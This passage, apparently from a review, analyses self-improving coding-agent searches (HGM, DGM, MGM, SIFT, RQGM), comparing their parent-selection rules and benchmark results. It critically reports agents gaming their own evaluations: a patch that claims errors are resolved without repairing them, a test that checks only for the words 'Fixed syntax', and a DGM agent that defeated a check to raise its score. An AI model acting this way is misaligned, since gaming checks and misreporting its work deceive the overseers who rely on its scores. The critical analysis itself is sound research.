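Wang and colleagues report that running steps in parallel introduces another bias. Easy tasks usually finish sooner, so an agent's first results come disproportionately from them. Many agents passed all of their first ten tests, and their pass rates then dropped quickly. The bias was barely visible after more than 50 tests per agent, but few agents get that many in a small search. With 800 tests and 55 agents, the average is under 15 tests per agent, and at most 16 agents can reach 50.

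HGM thus overestimates new agents when it has the least other evidence about them. A childless agent's CMP estimate is its own score, so the bias directly affects which parent HGM chooses. B2's score of 9 out of 10 could easily be inflated in this way. Later results from B2 and its children would correct the estimate, but only after HGM had used modifications and tests on them.

### How the rule differs from DGM's

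Wang and colleagues describe the selection rules of earlier systems as greedy. That fits SICA, but DGM's weighted random draw is only partly greedy.

| Decision | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|
| When to make a new agent | Every round | When $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents |
| Which agent to modify | Random draw weighted towards high scores and few children | Thompson sampling on the clade's results |
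| What to test | The newest agent, in batches | Any agent, one task at a time |
| What to return | The agent with the highest measured score | The best-belief agent |

DGM and HGM differ mainly in how children affect their parent's chance of being chosen for modification. In DGM, every working child lowers that chance by the same rule, whether it was an improvement or a failure. HGM takes the children's performance into account, so a parent with nine strong children can keep a high estimate. DGM's rule has the advantage of directing the search to neglected agents, such as B1 in the example, without requiring much information about them. HGM concentrates its modifications on fewer agents, which helps only if its estimates are good.

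HGM also spends fewer tests on each agent. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reports that 51.3% of the agents in DGM's SWE-bench run passed its ten-task editing check. If the agents that fail stop after 10 tests and the others take 60, 800 tests are enough for about 22 agents. HGM produces more than twice as many with 800 tests. Algorithm 1 has no separate check for broken agents, but an agent that fails its first few tests will rarely be chosen for another.

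HGM and DGM modify agents in largely the same way. Liu and colleagues criticise both for basing each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, usually a failed one, although the archive contains many other attempts. MGM keeps HGM's rule for choosing between agents and adds two kinds of edit. In the first, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness. In the second, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch, and adapts what worked for the other agent to its own code.

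Agents can also write their own selection rules. In a side experiment in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues started with random parent selection and let the agents rewrite the rule. The agents produced methods familiar from bandit research, including one that gives a bonus to options with little evidence. Performance reached 0.491 (confidence interval 0.387 to 0.512), compared with 0.532 (0.384 to 0.586) under a handwritten rule based on scores and numbers of children. The intervals overlap so much that the handwritten rule may be no better, but the agents did not find a strong rule in every run.

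### What the agents changed in themselves

Wang and colleagues read the agents' patches, which list the lines of code each edit adds and removes. They highlight an agent that makes several rounds of changes within one self-modification step. They describe it as "self-motivated", since no human told it to repeat the process, and suggest that this could create arbitrary levels of meta-improvement.

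The paper's example patch is less impressive. It adds a function that is supposed to diagnose and repair errors after a failed test. If a Python module is missing, the function only records that it "would attempt to install" the module. It does not repair syntax errors either, and a code comment describes this part as a demonstration of what could be done. The function then returns a value meaning that it has resolved the errors. The loop that lets the agent revise its work after a failed test existed before this patch.

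They also found patches nested inside other patches, with several plus and minus signs at the start of a line, because some agents saved a record of their changes in their own code folder and the next patch included it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this format could encourage long-sighted self-improvement, because it shows how one modification affects the next. A simpler explanation is that the agents left log files in the folder and later patches included them. The printed example also includes a test that the agent wrote for repairing syntax errors, which checks only that the repaired file contains the words "Fixed syntax". Wang and colleagues do not measure whether any of these changes improved the agents' scores.

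These methods run code that no one has reviewed. Wang and colleagues ran HGM in a sandbox isolated from other systems. They warn anyone using their released code that model-written programs may behave destructively through lack of skill or poor alignment, though they consider openly malicious behaviour highly unlikely with the models they used. Liu and colleagues ran MGM in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host computer's files.

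Even in a sandbox, which protects the computer, an agent can inflate the test scores that guide the search. Zhang and colleagues report that an agent in DGM raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the problem the check was meant to detect. In HGM, such a false pass would also raise the estimates of all the agent's ancestors.

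## What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested whether clade results predict how well an agent's descendants will do, and whether a search that uses those results finds better coding agents. HGM does clearly better in the prediction test, although the comparison is uneven. In the search test, HGM's final agents solve two more tasks than DGM's on each benchmark.

### Predicting the best descendant

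The true CMP can't be observed because it is an average over possible futures. Wang and colleagues therefore used the trees from finished searches to give each agent an "empirical CMP", the highest pass rate among its descendants. They excluded the agent itself so that its own score wouldn't appear in both the prediction and the target. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the empirical CMP and each system's prediction. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

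For SICA and DGM, the prediction is the agent's own pass rate. HGM's CMP estimate pools all the tests in a clade, including those of the best descendant, so it would partly contain the answer. The researchers therefore removed the agent's own tests and the whole child branch that contains the best descendant. If $b^*$ is the child at the head of that branch, $n$ is an agent's own number of tests and $n^C$ is its clade's number, HGM's prediction for agent $a$ is

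$$\frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) - n_{\text{success}}(a) - n^C_{\text{success}}(b^*)}{n^C(a) - n(a) - n^C(b^*)}$$

If an agent has three children and its best descendant is in the first child's branch, this is the pass rate of the other two branches. The weighted rows below give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Correlation | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
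| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

HGM has the highest correlation in every row, but the three systems were almost certainly not scored on the same tree. SICA and DGM make the same prediction, so their unweighted correlations would be identical on one tree. The systems' trees differ in the spread of good and bad agents and in the number of tests per agent, and both affect a correlation. A fairer check would correlate agents' own pass rates with empirical CMP inside HGM's tree, but Wang and colleagues do not report this correlation.

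HGM's prediction exists only for agents with at least two tested child branches, because removing an only branch leaves nothing to predict from. If the trees came from the 800-test searches described below, each of HGM's had about 55 agents, of which at most 27 could have had two children. With 27 independent agents, a correlation of 0.512 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.75, which easily includes the results for SICA and DGM. The interval for 0.873 is about 0.74 to 0.94, so HGM's lead on Polyglot is harder to attribute to chance. But agents on the same branch often share a best descendant, so they aren't independent and the real intervals are wider.

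HGM's own search may also produce some of the correlation. It gives more children to clades that test well, and a larger clade has more chances of containing a very high score. Inheriting the same parent's code also tends, by itself, to give sibling branches similar pass rates. So the correlations are decent evidence that HGM can identify good places to search, but much weaker evidence that it measures an agent's skill at improving itself.

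### HGM against DGM and SICA

To compare the search methods, Wang and colleagues gave HGM, DGM and SICA the same initial agent and a budget of 800 tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the test tasks. On Polyglot, they used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model for these roles. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

| System | SWE-bench score | Tasks of 60 | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Tasks of 59 | CPU-hours |
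|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | 24 | – | 20.3% | 12 | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 | did not finish | 25.4% | 15 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 32 | 1,231 | 27.1% | 16 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 34 | 517 | 30.5% | 18 | 347 |

The task counts are calculated from the published percentages. The Polyglot percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59, but not out of 60 or the full benchmark's 225. SICA's SWE-bench search failed after 360 tests because its requests repeatedly exceeded the language model's length limit, so its 50.0% result comes from less than half the budget.

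A lead of two tasks is too small to show that HGM finds better agents than DGM. Even in the most favourable case, where HGM's final agent solved every task that DGM's did plus two more, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.5, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this one-sided half the time. Results also vary between repeated searches. Zhang and colleagues' three DGM runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, roughly the size of HGM's lead. HGM came first on both benchmarks, which would happen one time in nine if the three systems were equally good.

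The savings in computing time are much larger, with DGM using 2.4 times as many CPU-hours as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot. These figures count allocated CPU-hours, which include time when a reserved processor is idle. HGM reduces that idle time by running asynchronously, which would work with any rule for choosing parents.

HGM's flexible testing also lets it create many more agents than DGM from 800 tests, and the budget doesn't count the extra modifications. HGM differs from DGM in the clade rule, flexible testing and asynchronous running all at once. Wang and colleagues report one search per system and benchmark, and they report no results for HGM with just one of these parts removed. The most useful missing experiment would choose parents by their own test results and keep everything else the same.

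### What "human-level" means

The claim of "human-level coding agent development" in the paper's title rests on a larger search, with 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues gave the initial agent only a command-line tool, to avoid building in their own ideas about design. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They report that this beat every human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the public leaderboard.

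The search had used the same 500 tasks, so some of the gain could be specific to them. The researchers therefore tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, which includes 207 tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people.

| Scaffold and language model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HGM's initial agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
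| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's final agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's final agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

HGM's final agent solved 11 more of the unseen tasks than its initial agent did, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The gain on the tasks used in the search was 8.2 points, so much of the improvement seems to carry over to new tasks.

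The "human-level" claim is based on comparing the last two rows. HGM's agent is ahead by one task out of 207, or two out of 300, but it uses a different language model from SWE-agent. Wang and colleagues do not give the initial agent's score with GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of the 57.3% comes from the evolved scaffold. A better comparison uses GPT-5 mini in both scaffolds, where HGM leads by one task out of 207 and about four out of 300.

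"Human-level" therefore means that an automatically developed scaffold did about as well as the best human-designed scaffold with officially checked results on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard of September 2025. Nobody compared the agent with human programmers. Matching the best human-designed scaffold is still a good result for a search that began with a single tool.

Language models may have seen SWE-bench tasks in training, so Wang and colleagues also tested HGM's agent on the newer tasks in SWE-bench-Live. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it scored 27.0% on the Lite version, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. This comparison again combines the effects of the scaffold and the model.

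The older benchmarks have much less room for improvement in 2026. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. Their initial agent solved 68.3% before any self-modification, compared with the 56.7% that HGM's search had reached with GPT-5 mini. On the full Polyglot benchmark, their final scaffold scored 93.3% with Qwen and 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They warn that public benchmark tasks may be in the models' training data.

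Iacob and colleagues moved to DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of 113 longer tasks from 91 code repositories. GPT-6 Astra solves between 67% and 74% of them with a minimal scaffold, depending on how much reasoning it does. A new scaffold therefore has fewer failures to fix than one did in 2025, and small test sets make the remaining differences hard to measure.

### Later systems that keep the clade rule

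The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), from August 2026, chooses parents as HGM does but lets agents learn from comparisons between attempts. Liu and colleagues ran both systems from the same initial agent and gave each 200 tests and 24 modifications.

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot (59 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| MGM | 78.3% | 93.2% |
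| MGM without comparisons across tasks | – | 79.7% |
| MGM without comparisons across branches | – | 74.6% |

HGM's gain of about 16 tasks on Polyglot is much larger than any in Wang and colleagues' 800-test comparison, and a separate team reported it. MGM then beat HGM by nine tasks on Polyglot and three on SWE-bench. Both systems use the clade rule, so better edits can apparently make a large difference without a change to the rule.

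Removing either kind of comparison eliminates almost all of MGM's lead over HGM, and the version without comparisons across branches solves two fewer tasks than HGM. The two kinds of edit may work well only in combination, or the results may vary a lot between searches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few searches because of the cost. None of their versions removes the clade rule.

HGM's Polyglot scaffold transferred poorly to other benchmarks. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it scored 13.3%, below the initial agent's 16.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual it scored 43.3%, only slightly above the initial agent's 41.7%. MGM's scaffold scored 26.7% and 55.0% on the same two benchmarks. HGM did better when the benchmark stayed the same and the model changed. Its SWE-bench scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45% to 70%, but the initial scaffold may have suited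 that model badly, since the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 50% with it.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) also keeps HGM's selection rule. Iacob and colleagues combined that rule with hyperagents to make their baseline, HGM-H. On DeepSWE, RQGM adds an evolving code reviewer that grades each patch alongside the benchmark's tests. The table gives scores on 28 DeepSWE tasks that neither search had used, at three levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra.

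| Scaffold | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, the starting point | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| HGM-H | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| RQGM | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

At low effort, RQGM solved two more tasks than HGM-H. This lead reflects the added reviewer and isn't evidence about the clade rule, which both systems use. The HGM-H row is more informative about HGM. Its search ran at low effort, where the resulting scaffold scored about six points higher than the simple one it started from. At high effort, when the strong model had time to reason, the scaffold was no better than the simple one.

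Iacob and colleagues' paper-review experiment comes closer to comparing HGM's search with DGM's. The reviewer that HGM-H evolved predicted 88 of 100 accept-or-reject decisions correctly, compared with 73 for the best published reviewer from the original hyperagents, which used a DGM-style search. But the two searches differed in their language models and budgets, so the 15-point gap can't be attributed to how they chose parents.

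### Searching without clades

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, object that HGM gives agents different random tasks, so an agent can look good because its tasks were easy. Their system, SIFT, tests agents on a fixed set of 50 tasks and doesn't wait for the results before building on a new agent. A judge model first reads the agent's source code and compares it with up to ten strong agents in the archive. SIFT turns the wins and losses into a strength $\theta_i$ for each agent, using the Bradley–Terry model:

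$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

It then chooses agent $i$ as a parent with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\alpha r_b(i) - \beta r_a(i) - \eta \log(1 + v_i)\right)$$

Here $r_b$ is the agent's rank by judged strength, $r_a$ is its rank by test accuracy, and $v_i$ is how often it has been a parent. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the importance of each term. If an agent's tests are still pending, the formula uses its parent's accuracy. The formula does not use descendants' results, and like DGM's rule it steers the search away from agents that have often been parents.

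SIFT scored 31.1% in 224 CPU-hours with the same Qwen3-Coder models that Wang and colleagues used in their Polyglot comparison. Fu and colleagues compared this with HGM's 30.5% in 347 hours, but SIFT's score covers all 225 tasks and HGM's appears to cover 59. The scores are too close, and the test sets too different, to rank the two, but the results suggest that a search can reach roughly HGM's level without using clades. Fu and colleagues also found that most of SIFT's speed came from running modifications and tests in parallel. This makes it more likely that much of HGM's time saving also came from running asynchronously.

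Fu and colleagues repeated one of their searches three times, with o3-mini solving the tasks, and these runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. That spread is about as large as HGM's lead over DGM, even though each of these scores is based on almost four times as many tasks as the scores in that comparison.

Their experiment on TerminalBench, a set of longer command-line tasks, gives another reason to distrust small test sets. The initial agent solved 14 of the 50 search tasks, and the best-scoring agent solved 19. But in three runs on the full set of 89 tasks, the best-scoring agent averaged 25.0 and the initial one 26.0. The agent the judge chose had solved 18 of the 50 and averaged 32.7 on the full set. One explanation is that the top scorer's main addition, a checker for its own work, was switched off by default in its code. The judge detected this.

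An agent's own score on 50 tasks can thus be a poor guide, as Wang and colleagues argue. Pooling its descendants' scores or reading its code can provide more evidence. SIFT's judge can assess an agent before it has any descendants, but in the strongest runs the judge was a more capable model than the one solving the tasks.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) does not test HGM, but compares a different method with a DGM-style search. The method chooses parents in pairs, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from others in the archive. Each parent sees the other's code changes and test logs before producing a child. The paper reports 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for the DGM-style search, and 88.3% against 68.3% on Polyglot. The two SWE-bench scores seem to come from different task sets, since 56.7% fits 34 of 60 tasks but no whole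 number out of 500, while 71.0% fits 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60.

Sharing experience also creates a problem for clade scores, which are designed for agents with one parent each. Weng and colleagues' best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the best agent from the DGM-style search. MGM has a similar problem when an agent learns from one on another branch. It records the child only under the edited agent, so the clade score of the agent that supplied the useful example does not count the child.
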